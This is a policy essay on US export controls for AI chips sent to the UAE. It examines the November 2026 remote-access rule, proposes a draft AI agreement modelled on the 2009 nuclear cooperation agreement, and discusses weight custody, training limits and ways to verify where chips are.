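The July list covers who receives chips. It has little bearing on who uses them over a network, because BIS advised in 2009, and again in 2014, that renting out computing power is not an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, explains that a data centre abroad could therefore rent chips to a customer in a country where shipping the same chips would have required a licence. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items*, BIS already required a licence for chips going to a Chinese company's own site in a third country. The company could avoid that requirement by renting chips instead of buying them.

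The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, makes renting much harder. It is an interim final rule, so it applies at once while the public has 60 days to comment. Throughout, the rule calls AI "Super Intelligence", the administration's name for it, which was introduced by an executive order and does not imply machines smarter than people.

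The rule requires a licence for advanced chips if the supplier knows they will go to a data centre providing "significant" computing power to companies based in Macau or in a country under an American arms embargo, such as China. Companies whose ultimate parent is based in one of these places also count. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. An Nvidia H100 scores roughly 15,800, so the limit is about 760 H100s. That is less than 1 per cent of what G42 could buy under its November 2025 authorisation.

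Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that linked data centres count as one, so operators cannot get round the limit by spreading a customer over several sites. The licence requirement also applies if a data centre takes on Chinese customers after the chips have arrived, even if its operator had no part in the original sale. Data centres, chip exporters and foreign chip factories must check who directly or indirectly owns their customers. The recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies are exempt. A data centre that already had Chinese customers above the limit has until mid-February 2027 to get a licence.

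The same rule extended the ordinary licence requirement for chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. BIS added these countries to "the current license requirements", so the July arrangement for the UAE presumably continues. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that American companies can avoid the new requirement in the five countries by filing monthly reports. The July list has no such reporting condition for chips, although it includes several of the same companies.

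But the control on data centres applies "wherever located", and the July list gives no exemption from it. BIS wrote in July that a listing does not override Part 744, which contains the new control. Suppose G42 rents 1,000 H100s in Abu Dhabi to a Dubai firm whose parent company is in Shenzhen. The chips arrived without a licence, and the tenant is formally Emirati, but G42 would now need a licence to serve it. G42 would not need one for 500 chips, unless the firm or another Chinese customer had several hundred more at a linked site.

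The arrangement depends on operators finding out who their customers are. A Chinese company could rent chips through a rotating set of shell companies, much as the Mayrow network allegedly bought electronics in Dubai, and shell companies are cheaper to set up than a shipping operation.

The November rule puts some pressure on the Emirati state. BIS will look for countries that tolerate evasion, and the possible consequences include import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips and a worse export-control status. The UAE could lose its place in A:5 if it let its data centres ignore the rule. But the UAE never agreed to these penalties, and they concern only customers from China and the other listed countries. An Emirati company can still use any number of chips to train its own model.

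### Eighteen days without Fable 5

The November rule also formally repealed the AI Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights. BIS had shown in June that it could restrict a model without relying on that category.

On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department sent a letter to Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that the department used export controls to bar Anthropic from giving any foreign national its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) noted that the ban applied to foreigners inside the United States and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone late that night, presumably because it could not quickly sort its users by nationality.

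Lutnick withdrew the letter on 30 June. He cited a new evaluation of the "diversion risks" and declared that the models no longer needed a licence, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Anthropic had by then agreed to security commitments, according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*. Access began to return on 1 July. The government had also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

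The order showed host states that they could lose access to an American model even with the chips on their own soil. A company in Abu Dhabi that relied on Fable 5 lost it overnight. Washington did not need the UAE's help because it gave the order to an American company. The order also reached further than export controls usually had. According to Wiley's alert, BIS had long held that letting foreigners use software on an American server was not an export, provided they could not download it.

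The power depends on the developer controlling the weights. If G42 had held its own copy of Fable 5, the letter might have made further use illegal, but Anthropic could not have switched that copy off. The power is also blunt. American customers lost the models too, so a government might hesitate to use it over a security lapse at a single foreign data centre.

### Does a revocable listing give more leverage?

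In the nuclear case, the UAE had to bring the Additional Protocol into force before the United States could license any exports under the agreement. With chips, the order was reversed, and G42 got nearly nine months of licence-free buying before the date by which it is supposed to become American. The UAE is not a party to the July rule, so it cannot break the rule as it could break a treaty. The United States is not bound to keep the rule either, and this administration or the next could remove G42 from the list or add many more names.

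A defender of the rule could reply that a permission Washington can withdraw at any time disciplines the UAE better than a nuclear agreement that runs until 2039. Under the nuclear agreement, the United States has to wait for a serious breach before it can take anything back, and must then pay for what it takes. BIS can remove G42 whenever it likes, without paying anything or removing other companies. The defender could add that the UAE will always want the next shipment because AI chips need regular replacement.

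The argument is right that if American officials discovered G42 was passing chips to a Chinese company, the ability to stop sales immediately would be worth more than an article about consultations. But it is wrong about the 2009 agreement, which never entitled the UAE to a single shipment. American officials could still refuse to authorise any given export, so the United States had both a binding promise and case-by-case control. In July 2026 it gave up case-by-case control for the main Emirati buyers without getting a binding promise in return. The old chip licences therefore gave American officials more power to refuse sales than the list does.

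A threat also has to come with a clear demand. G42 knows that it must not serve large Chinese customers without a licence and that it should become American in some way, but the two rules don't specify what standard of security would keep it on the list. The UAE knows even less about what keeps it in A:5. BIS's reasons for the upgrade included help in a war and a great deal of investment, so Emirati officials could reasonably, and perhaps correctly, conclude that staying on good terms with the White House matters more than passing an audit.

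The leverage also shrinks as the chips arrive. With no cap, a listed buyer that fears removal has a strong reason to order early, and chips already in Abu Dhabi would keep working for years after BIS removed their owner from the list. American law would still restrict reselling them, and the November rule would still restrict renting them to Chinese companies. But the Emirati state would have no obligations to the United States over the chips, whereas its nuclear obligations can outlast the nuclear agreement.

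Removal would also cause problems for Washington. BIS could target G42 alone, but G42 reportedly owns the site on which OpenAI's models are supposed to run. The UAE knows that American companies would probably lobby hard against a step that stranded their own machines.

A permission that can be revoked quickly is therefore good for punishing a violation that everyone recognises, but poor for settling in advance what counts as one. It also depends on which officials are in charge. In *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security took the unusual step of announcing that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had written the November rule. The UAE dealt with one set of officials in July and could be dealing with another by the spring.

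BIS will have one good opportunity in April 2027, when G42's approval comes up for renewal. The United States could make renewal depend on published terms for inspections and weight custody, and on a commitment from the Emirati government to back those terms. So far, the only condition the United States has announced is that G42 become an American company.

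## What a binding AI agreement would have to say

The Emirati government itself gave up uranium enrichment, in a published agreement that it cannot change alone. It has made no comparable promise about AI. If Washington wanted one, the drafters would have less existing text to copy from than they might expect.

### Proposals that borrow from the nuclear system

*Chips for Peace* (O'Keefe, 2024) proposed a club of states with three commitments. Members would regulate the most capable AI systems at home, share the benefits with countries that would otherwise miss out, and keep dangerous models and the chips needed to make them away from non-members. A state that broke the rules would risk expulsion and the loss of its chip supply. O'Keefe drew loosely on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, but conceded that AI chips have far more harmless uses than highly enriched uranium.

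Belfield (2025), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes an International AI Agency that would check whether each country properly regulates its largest training runs. Under a separate Secure Chips Agreement, countries without the agency's certification could not import advanced chips. The agency could not stop a shipment by itself. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) points out that the IAEA has the same limitation, because supplier states control exports. The chip agreement would also depend on supplier states continuing to cooperate, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) doubts that shared export controls could survive if one member decided to break them.

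Other proposals would bind AI developers more directly. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) suggests a treaty that sets a threshold of computing power. Auditors would examine the models, security and management of developers above it, and a network of government safety institutes could order a pause. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes much further, proposing that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans all training above a set size. Each country would promise neither to carry out such training nor to permit it on its territory, according to the *Summary* (2026) by MIRI, a research institute that campaigns against building superintelligence. Smaller runs above a second threshold would have to be reported and would need inspectors' approval.

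Governments have been more cautious. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries and the European Commission asked UN members to consider a new body that would set standards and verify compliance, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India did not sign.

All these plans involve many countries, and most would restrict American developers too. The 2009 agreement was a much narrower bargain between one supplier and one customer. A few American proposals are closer to this model. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) urged Washington to use chips as leverage for deals with "geopolitical swing states", and the New Lines Institute (2026) proposed tiers of chip-security regulation for cooperation with the UAE. But nobody seems to have worked out the terms of a 123 agreement for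 AI compute. The draft here is therefore based on the 2009 text, with ideas from the AI proposals where the nuclear clauses don't fit.

### The 2009 clauses, adapted

| Clause | Nuclear agreement of 2009 | Draft AI agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Supplied items and the nuclear material that comes from using them | American chips, listed by serial number, and American model weights |
| Renunciation | No enrichment or reprocessing in the UAE, whoever supplies the plant | No training in the UAE above an agreed amount of computing, whoever makes the chips, unless the US consents |
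| Custody | Both governments approve storage sites | An American operator holds frontier weights in a separate enclosure |
| Retransfer | No transfer to unauthorised people, or abroad without consent | The same for chips and weights, plus a limit on renting chips to named foreign users |
| Security standard | At least the level the IAEA recommends | A named standard, with an outside assessor |
| Military use | None | No work on weapons of mass destruction; no use by other countries' armed forces without consent |
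| Inspection | The IAEA, with American inspectors as a fallback | American inspectors, plus a third party that both governments accept |
| Cessation and return | US may stop cooperating, reclaim items at market value and terminate | US may stop exports, have weights deleted, buy back chips and terminate |
| Equal terms | Consultation if a neighbour gets better terms | Consultation with a deadline, then release from the renunciation |
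| Survival | Controls last while relevant items remain in the UAE | Chip controls last until the chips are scrapped; weight controls have no end date |

The scope clause has to settle whether the agreement covers only the exported chips or also the models trained on them. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Agreement for Cooperation* (2009) covers nuclear material "produced through the use of" supplied equipment, which gave the United States a say over plutonium that it never exported. If an AI agreement copied that phrase, Washington would have a say over every model that an Emirati company trained on Nvidia chips. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute has published the weights of its Falcon models for anyone to download. If the agreement also copied the nuclear retransfer clause, each such release would need American consent. That seems excessive for a model well behind the leaders,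 so the draft excludes the host's own models unless their training crosses the threshold.

A ban on all military use would contradict American policy, because the July 2026 rule lets the Emirati armed forces buy advanced chips without a licence. The draft instead bans particular uses. That limit is weaker than Article 9 of the nuclear agreement and harder to check, since the same model can plan a delivery route for a supermarket or an army.

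For physical security, the 2009 text could name an IAEA document and any later revisions that both governments accepted. AI has no equivalent with the same standing. Belfield suggests using five security levels devised by the research organisation RAND. The third should stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and the fifth is for attacks by the most capable states. Belfield wrote in 2024 that no AI company had reached even the third, so requiring the fifth from the first day might keep American models out of the UAE. Setting a date for reaching each level would be better. The standard should also cover evacuation. Just Security reports that Iranian drones and missiles made building data centres in the UAE difficult and dangerous in early summer 2026, and staff who have to leave within an hour need a way to destroy the model weights first.

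AI has no equivalent of the IAEA, so the draft starts from the nuclear agreement's fallback, which is to use American inspectors. This leaves open whether they could recognise a forbidden training run and whether anyone could enforce the return of chips or the deletion of weights.

The equal-terms clause should be stronger than the original. In 2009 the UAE got only a right to talks, and the Saudi agreement has shown how little protection that may give. The draft would give the two governments 180 days to restore equal terms, after which the UAE could drop its renunciation but would keep its other duties. The risk for the United States is that one generous deal with Saudi Arabia could undo the limit in both countries. That risk would also make an American negotiator think harder before offering such a deal.

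Thirty years is much too long for an agreement about chips. Ten years with a review every two would be more sensible. Article 7 of the nuclear agreement can lapse once no relevant American items remain in the UAE. That takes decades with used fuel but might take only a few years with chips. The draft therefore keeps the training limit in force for the agreement's full term, even if the UAE scraps its last American chip early.

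### What would the UAE renounce?

The UAE could run reactors without enriching uranium itself, but AI has no step that is both as dangerous and as easy to give up. Four possible promises each capture part of what made the nuclear promise useful.

The UAE could promise never to possess the weights of the most capable AI models. Without the weights, an Emirati company could not remove an American model's safeguards, pass the model to someone else, or keep running it after a quarrel with Washington. The UAE would give up little today, because American companies mostly sell the use of their best models and keep the weights. The main drawback is dependence on those companies, as customers of Fable 5 found in June 2026.

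The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 already defined which model weights to control. It covered the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations (a 1 followed by 26 zeros), according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. BIS has since repealed the rule, but a treaty drafter could still use its wording. The agreement would also have to define "possess", which is harder. If an encrypted copy sits on a server in a G42 building and only Microsoft has the key, G42 probably should not count as possessing it. The test should be who can decrypt, copy or alter the weights.

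If this promise covered only American weights, it would be a condition on supplied goods, like Article 6 of the nuclear agreement. To match Article 7, it would have to cover frontier weights that Emirati engineers had trained, which would amount to a ban on training.

Training is the closest counterpart to enrichment, since both use a lot of expensive equipment to turn something widely available into something scarce. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) describes several ways to limit training. A limit can apply to the total operations in a training run or to the operations per second of a group of chips. BIS uses a third measure, total processing performance, for data centres with Chinese customers.

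A number of chips can be converted into the time they would need for a training run of a given size. An Nvidia H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second at the precision normally used for training, and perhaps 40 per cent of that in a real run. At that rate, one chip would take about 2.9 million days to perform 10^26 operations. The chips that G42 could buy under its November 2025 authorisation, equivalent to about 90,000 H100s, would take roughly a month. The 760 or so H100s that a data centre may provide to Chinese customers without a licence would take more than ten years.

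A limit set as a number of operations also goes out of date, whereas uranium enriched to 20 per cent is as close to weapons grade now as it was in 2009. Belfield estimates that training GPT-4, released in 2023, took 2 × 10^25 operations, and thought a run of 2 × 10^29 possible by 2030. Steady growth between those points would put the largest run of 2026 at about 10^27, ten times the old American threshold. Meanwhile, developers learn to get more from the same computing, so a model trained below the threshold in 2030 could be more capable than one trained above it today.

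Whether the threshold should rise or fall over time depends on its purpose. CNAS (2025) calls for safeguards that stop the UAE and Saudi Arabia from overtaking the American lead in compute. For that purpose, the threshold can rise every year as the leaders pull ahead. But if the purpose is to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, it should fall as training becomes more efficient. The 2009 negotiators never faced this choice. If an AI agreement left it open, the two governments would argue about it at every review.

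The number itself could go in a side document. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published with the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests keeping such figures out of a treaty's main text, much as the Non-Proliferation Treaty left the details of inspection to separate agreements. The 2009 agreement already has a suitable place, an administrative arrangement that officials can amend. This is convenient, but officials could also make the main promise meaningless with one unannounced change, so the article should require them to publish every new figure.

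The agreement would also have to say how to count further training of an existing model. Suppose an Emirati university downloads a very large published model and adjusts it slightly. If the count includes the computing used to train the original model, the university would break the promise. If it does not, a company could start from the best published model and get a very capable one while staying far below the limit. A reasonable compromise would count only computing done in the UAE, with a lower limit for work that starts from someone else's model.

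A training limit would be a greater sacrifice for the UAE than the ban on enrichment was, because the country had no enrichment programme in 2009 but does train AI models now. It could continue work on the scale of the largest Falcon model of 2023, which took an estimated 4 × 10^24 operations, roughly a twenty-fifth of a 10^26 limit, but it would give up the chance to catch up with the leaders. G42 has said it plans to use the campus mainly to run finished models. If so, the UAE should be able to accept the limit, and a refusal to discuss one would be some evidence that it plans to train larger models there.

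The third possibility is a promise not to serve named foreign users, above all Chinese companies. It would stop them from renting in Abu Dhabi the chips that they cannot buy, and the UAE would lose some business and some goodwill in Beijing. The clause would be nearly ready to write, since the November 2026 rule already defines which customers are covered and sets a limit on computing. That rule binds the companies involved, but a treaty clause would make the Emirati government responsible as well, so it would have to look for shell companies and punish operators who failed to do so. The promise would be well worth having, but it would only govern retransfer, so the UAE would not be renouncing anything it might do for itself.

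The UAE could also promise to buy no chips from rival suppliers such as Huawei. This is the easiest promise to define and, in one respect, the most useful to Washington, because a cut-off would hurt a host with no other supplier much more. But the UAE would lose most of its bargaining power, and the promise would depart from the 2009 agreement, which recognised both countries' right "to cooperate with other countries" and left the UAE free to buy South Korean reactors. The UAE could rightly say that a promise to buy only American chips looks like a sales contract presented as a security measure.

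A training limit that covered only American chips would create a real security concern, because it would give the host a reason to use Chinese ones. A limit on every make of chip would address this. The UAE could register all its advanced chips and their locations with a regulator, one of the measures that *Mechanisms to Verify* describes, and still be free to buy them from anyone.

The training limit is therefore the best candidate for the AI version of Article 7, even though it is the hardest to define and the most burdensome for the host. The promise about weights belongs in the custody clause, and the one about foreign users belongs in the retransfer clause. The draft softens the limit by allowing larger training runs with American consent, as South Korea's 2015 nuclear agreement did for enrichment. The UAE might still refuse, because American companies could train models of any size.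 In 2009 it accepted that kind of inequality only for a technology it had decided it did not need.

### Who would hold the weights?

The custody clause could take one of three forms:

1. The UAE shall not allow anyone to store or run frontier weights on its territory.
2. Frontier weights may enter the UAE only inside an enclosure run by an approved American operator. The operator alone shall hold the encryption keys and control entry, and shall erase the weights if the United States so orders.
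3. An approved Emirati organisation may hold frontier weights. It shall not copy, alter or transfer them without American consent, and shall delete them when the agreement ends.

The first is the safest for the United States. Emirati customers would send their requests to data centres in other countries, and the campus would run older models, published models and the UAE's own models. But it comes too late, because Microsoft already appears to run leading American models on chips in the UAE. Stargate UAE would also lose much of its purpose if OpenAI could not bring its models there.

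The second resembles the "black box" plan for Saudi enrichment and also fits current ideas for AI exports. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends that the government's AI export programme include cloud services run by American companies. Where foreign partners worry about sovereignty, it favours data centres in their own countries with confidential computing, which keeps data and weights encrypted except inside a protected part of the chip.

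The agreement would have to say whether Emirati police may enter the enclosure without the operator's permission, who fights a fire there, and whether an Emirati court can order the operator to hand over a machine. Embassies have rules for such situations, and an AI agreement could settle them in a few sentences. If G42 owns the building, the lease should let the American operator stay long enough to erase everything, even during a dispute over rent.

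The third option, host custody, gives the UAE what it would most like, a model that Washington cannot switch off. It also exposes the United States to the danger O'Keefe warns about, that a partner will leave the agreement and keep the assets. A reactor operator that leaves still needs new fuel, but a company with a copy of the weights needs nothing more from the developer. Host custody therefore makes sense only for models whose loss the United States could accept, perhaps those two or three years behind the best.

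The draft uses the second form for frontier weights and would allow the third for an agreed list of older models. As the list grew, the UAE would gain some protection from another sudden cut-off, which would make the training limit easier to accept.

### One campus under the draft

Suppose an Emirati company opens a 200-megawatt campus with 100,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. It owns the buildings and 20,000 of the chips. An American cloud company owns the other 80,000 and uses them to serve an American developer's newest model. Both companies register their chips, and the cloud company keeps the model's weights in an enclosure staffed by its own employees.

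The Emirati company wants to train a large Arabic-language model. Counting each GB300 as 2.5 H100s, its own chips would take about two months to reach 10^26 operations. If it also rented the American chips, the whole campus would get there in about twelve days. With the threshold at 10^26, the company would need American consent for either run. If the two governments had raised the threshold to 10^27, the company's own chips would need about nineteen months to reach it, and few developers would commit all their chips to one run for that long. The number of chips would then limit the company more than the clause would. Chips are also easier to count than operations, and the Carnegie Endowment (2024) noted that country-by-country caps on computing power were already under discussion in Washington before the AI Diffusion Rule.

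Next, a Dubai firm with a Chinese parent company rents 400 of the Emirati company's chips, enough to need a licence under the November rule. Under the draft, the Emirati regulator would also have to find out who owned the tenant and stop the service if there was no licence. If the regulator did nothing after a warning, the UAE itself would be in breach, and the United States could suspend exports to the whole country.

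Finally, the American developer decides to leave. It withdraws its keys, and the cloud company erases the weights while inspectors watch. The cloud company can sell its chips only to an approved buyer. The Emirati company keeps its buildings, its 20,000 chips and its Arabic model, so the developer's departure would hurt the campus but not close it.

### Three legal routes

The quickest route is an executive agreement, which the President could probably sign without a vote in Congress if the United States promised only permissions it can already grant. The State Department would still have to send Congress the text afterwards. BIS could then amend its July list to keep Emirati companies on it only while the agreement was in force.

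An executive agreement would bind the UAE, but the American permissions would still depend on regulations that BIS can rewrite. US chip policy has been unusually changeable. In late February the Commerce Department sent other agencies a draft rule that would have made foreign operators of very large AI clusters invest in American AI infrastructure, then withdrew it, according to Tom's Hardware's *US govt revokes controversial AI hardware export rule that would mandate investments*. An Emirati negotiator might reasonably hesitate to trade a ten-year limit on training for a place on a list that BIS could eliminate in a day.

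The second route is a new statute modelled on section 123. It would bar exports of advanced chips above a certain quantity to any host state without an agreement, set minimum terms for those agreements, and give Congress the same 90-day review. Both houses would have to pass the bill and, if the President vetoed it, vote to override the veto. The statute would also have to supersede the July rule, because the UAE has little reason to sign an agreement to get chips it can already buy.

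A related bill in Congress, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would make the Commerce Department notify two committees at least 30 days before licensing certain advanced chips for China and other "countries of concern", and Congress could pass a resolution to block the sale. Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, explains that the bill copies the law on arms exports. Members have introduced about 300 resolutions under that law, but none has ultimately stopped a sale. The informal stage before notification matters more, because a senior committee member can put a hold on an arms sale and force the State Department to negotiate.

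The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill 42 to 2 in January 2026, although the White House's AI adviser opposed it. In July, lawmakers moved to add three chip-control measures, apparently including this one, to the annual defence bill (Chow, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*, 2026). On 3 December, Senate Banking Committee chairman Tim Scott signalled support for a group of chip measures that committee members want in the final defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026).

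But the AI OVERWATCH Act would do little about the UAE, which is not a country of concern. The January version would even make exports there easier for approved American cloud companies if they kept ownership and control of the chips. That resembles the enclosure option, but the bill relies on the American company, while Section 123 requires a promise from the foreign government. Still, Congress clearly can legislate here, since the Constitution gives it power over foreign commerce and the President's export controls rest largely on statutes.

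A treaty would need 67 Senate votes if every senator took part. The House would not vote on the treaty itself, but it would have to approve any new criminal penalties and funding for the inspectors. A treaty would make the most sense if the United States promised a long-term supply of chips or models that future Presidents might want to cut off. It would work poorly for a training limit, because the limit will need to change often and major changes to the text would normally go back to the Senate.

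Washington needs no new law if it only wants to bind the UAE. A statute would add minimum terms, a public review and a better reason for the UAE to believe American promises. The UAE's nuclear agreement had all of these without being a treaty, so a statute is the best of the three routes if Congress can pass one. An executive agreement could come first and serve as a model for the statute.

### Promises about weights that companies own

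American companies own the weights covered by the custody clause, and neither government can simply sign on their behalf. A similar problem arose with the nuclear agreement because private companies sell reactors and fuel. The agreement allowed transfers through "authorized Persons" and barred the UAE from passing items to anyone unauthorised. Each government then controlled the companies under its own jurisdiction.

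An AI agreement could do the same. To become an authorised operator, a company would sign a custody undertaking with its own government, and the two governments would exchange lists of signatories. The United States already has a similar programme, the Data Center Validated End-User programme, which Chavez describes as approving operators in advance under strict compliance rules. The Emirati government would promise not to permit forbidden training on its territory, following the formula in MIRI's draft. It would then pass a law to enforce this against G42 and everyone else, much as it did for enrichment with Federal Law 6.

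But the Emirati regulator would be policing G42, a company close to its own government. O'Keefe expects states to be tempted to go easy on their national champions, and thinks such agreements work best when private companies do most of the development. This is a good reason to let outsiders inspect G42 instead of relying on reports from Abu Dhabi.

The American government's legal power over model weights is unclear. The June order against Anthropic relied on the Export Control Reform Act. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, calls the legal position unsettled, because a foreigner who uses a model on an American server never receives the software. A customer of Anthropic sued on 23 June, arguing that the order "exceeds every source of statutory authority". Commerce withdrew the order a week later, so the courts may never decide whether it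 was lawful.

Sending a copy of the weights to Abu Dhabi is a stronger case for export controls, because the file leaves the country. But with the AI Diffusion Rule gone, the regulations have no standing category for frontier weights. BIS could write a new one. A statute would be safer, since it could define the weights, require a licence to move them and authorise an order to erase them abroad. Rasser wants Congress to create an AI security review agency with emergency powers, and such an agency could also administer the custody undertakings.

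None of these powers would let the United States promise that a particular company will serve the UAE. It can forbid Anthropic or OpenAI to send weights to Abu Dhabi, but it has no obvious power to make either company send them. The most it could offer is a licence and a promise to "endeavor" to ensure supply, as it did with reactor fuel. If the UAE wanted a guaranteed supply of models in return for limiting its own training, it would need contracts with the companies that lasted as long as those limits.

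## What inspectors could check: nuclear material, chips and weights

A limit on training or a rule about weight custody would achieve little if nobody could tell whether the UAE was complying. The IAEA has verified nuclear commitments for decades, using methods that rely on nuclear material being impossible to copy. Much of this approach also works for chips, because they are physical objects. It is harder to apply to how chips are used, and it hardly works for weights, which can be copied.

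### How nuclear accounting works

A government under safeguards declares to the IAEA the layout of each nuclear facility and the form, quantity and movements of the material inside, and the operator keeps a running account of that material. Inspectors compare the account with the government's reports, then count and measure the material themselves. They seal containers to show later whether anyone has opened them, and leave cameras to record between visits. They also wipe surfaces to collect environmental samples, because enrichment and reprocessing leave tiny particles that are hard to clean away.

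In a nuclear material account, the opening stock, plus whatever arrived and minus whatever left, should equal the stock that inspectors find. Any difference is called "material unaccounted for". If someone takes fuel from a storage pool, the pool will be short by that amount even if the records don't show the removal.

Because no measurement is perfect, the IAEA has to decide how much missing material matters and how soon it must detect the loss. Its Safeguards Glossary defines a "significant quantity" as roughly the amount from which someone might be able to make a bomb, allowing for losses in manufacture. It defines "conversion time" as the time needed to turn the material into metal bomb parts, assuming the necessary plants already exist and work.

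| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The IAEA's time limit for detecting a loss should roughly match the conversion time, which is how long it would take to turn the material into bomb components, according to NPEC's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*. Inspectors therefore need to check plutonium metal much more often than fresh reactor fuel. The IAEA can accept longer detection times in countries where it is satisfied that nothing is undeclared, but reaching that conclusion takes a lot of evidence. Of the 137 states that had both full safeguards and the Additional Protocol in 2024,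 the IAEA reached it for only 75, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*.

At a power station like Barakah, the accounting is fairly simple because inspectors can count the fuel assemblies. For fresh fuel with 4 per cent uranium-235, a significant quantity is 1,875 kilograms of uranium, or four or five assemblies for a large reactor. Used fuel is about 1 per cent plutonium, so two assemblies contain roughly 8 kilograms of it. Each assembly is about four metres long and weighs more than half a tonne, and a used one is dangerously radioactive.

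Accounting is much harder at a plant that handles uranium or plutonium as gas, liquid or powder. If a reprocessing plant handled 8 tonnes of plutonium a year and could measure it only to within 1 per cent, the uncertainty would be 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. The UAE gave up enrichment and reprocessing, which also spared inspectors their most difficult accounting job.

### Counting and locating chips

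Like a fuel assembly, an AI chip has a serial number and leaves a gap if someone removes it. Nvidia sells GB300 chips in racks of 72, so the 35,000 chips that G42 received permission in November 2025 to buy would fill fewer than 500 racks. A small team could count those in a day or two.

Chips are also much easier to move than nuclear fuel, and they pass through more hands on the way to the customer. A chip may go from a server manufacturer to a distributor and then a reseller, and each sale is an opportunity for smuggling, a CSET researcher explains in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026). By one estimate, smugglers took more than 450,000 advanced chips into China in 2024 and 2025, but this is uncertain because nobody knows what share of the smuggling investigators have found. *Covert Compute* (Kondi 2026) traces likely routes through Chinese university purchases and South-East Asian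 trade. Even Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators on 3 December that he believed computers containing his company's chips were being smuggled (Mollman 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*).

CSET compared five ways to check where a chip is: visits by inspectors, chips sent in by mail, video inspections, inventory software and geolocation. It judged that only visits and ping-based geolocation were accurate, secure, repeatable and verifiable.

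In a ping-based check, a trusted server sends a signal to the chip and times the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes a millisecond or less, the chip must be within about 100 kilometres of the server. A slow reply is less informative, because ordinary networks add delays. CSET puts the accuracy at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). That is enough to show whether a chip is in Abu Dhabi or Shenzhen, but not which of two neighbouring data centres it is in.

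CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare the costs of physical inspections and pings. Inspections did not find more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any of them. That result may matter less for the UAE, where tens of thousands of chips could sit on a single campus and inspectors would need only one trip. CSET recommends visits as a follow-up to pings.

Software that verifies the location of chips is already in use. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States, newer cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, to install its Fleet Intelligence software. IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) reports that the tool verifies the identity and location of chips for audits by BIS. *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026) reports that it already monitors more than 100,000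 chips. Core42, G42's cloud business, would presumably count as a neocloud. But Nvidia gave no start date, and it has a commercial interest in continuing to sell chips.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress may require location checks by law. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act in March 2026, a week after prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro with diverting Nvidia chips to China, as *Chip Security Bill Advances in House After Super Micro Case* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reported. In July, lawmakers moved to add the act and two other chip measures to the annual defence bill, according to *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (Office of Senator Banks, 2026). The defence bill's final text is due this month.

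The committee's version would give the Commerce Department a year to require a security mechanism for advanced chips sent to any foreign country. It appears to have no exception for buyers that don't need a licence, so it should cover G42. The department could choose from on-site audits, company certifications, pings and other methods.

The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025) would let a company headquartered in the United States certify that its own chips are all accounted for, if the department is satisfied that it keeps them under secure control. If that wording survives, Microsoft could vouch for its own chips in Abu Dhabi. One possible reading of a BIS rule meant to make G42 more accountable is that the company should move its headquarters to the United States by April 2027. If it did, it might also be able to certify its own chips.

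The bill also calls for "periodic" audits, which need not be unannounced. *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (Rehman, 2026), by a blogger with no legal training, points out that inspections need to be random or at very short notice. This is a fair reading of the bill, and the wording is easy to fix.

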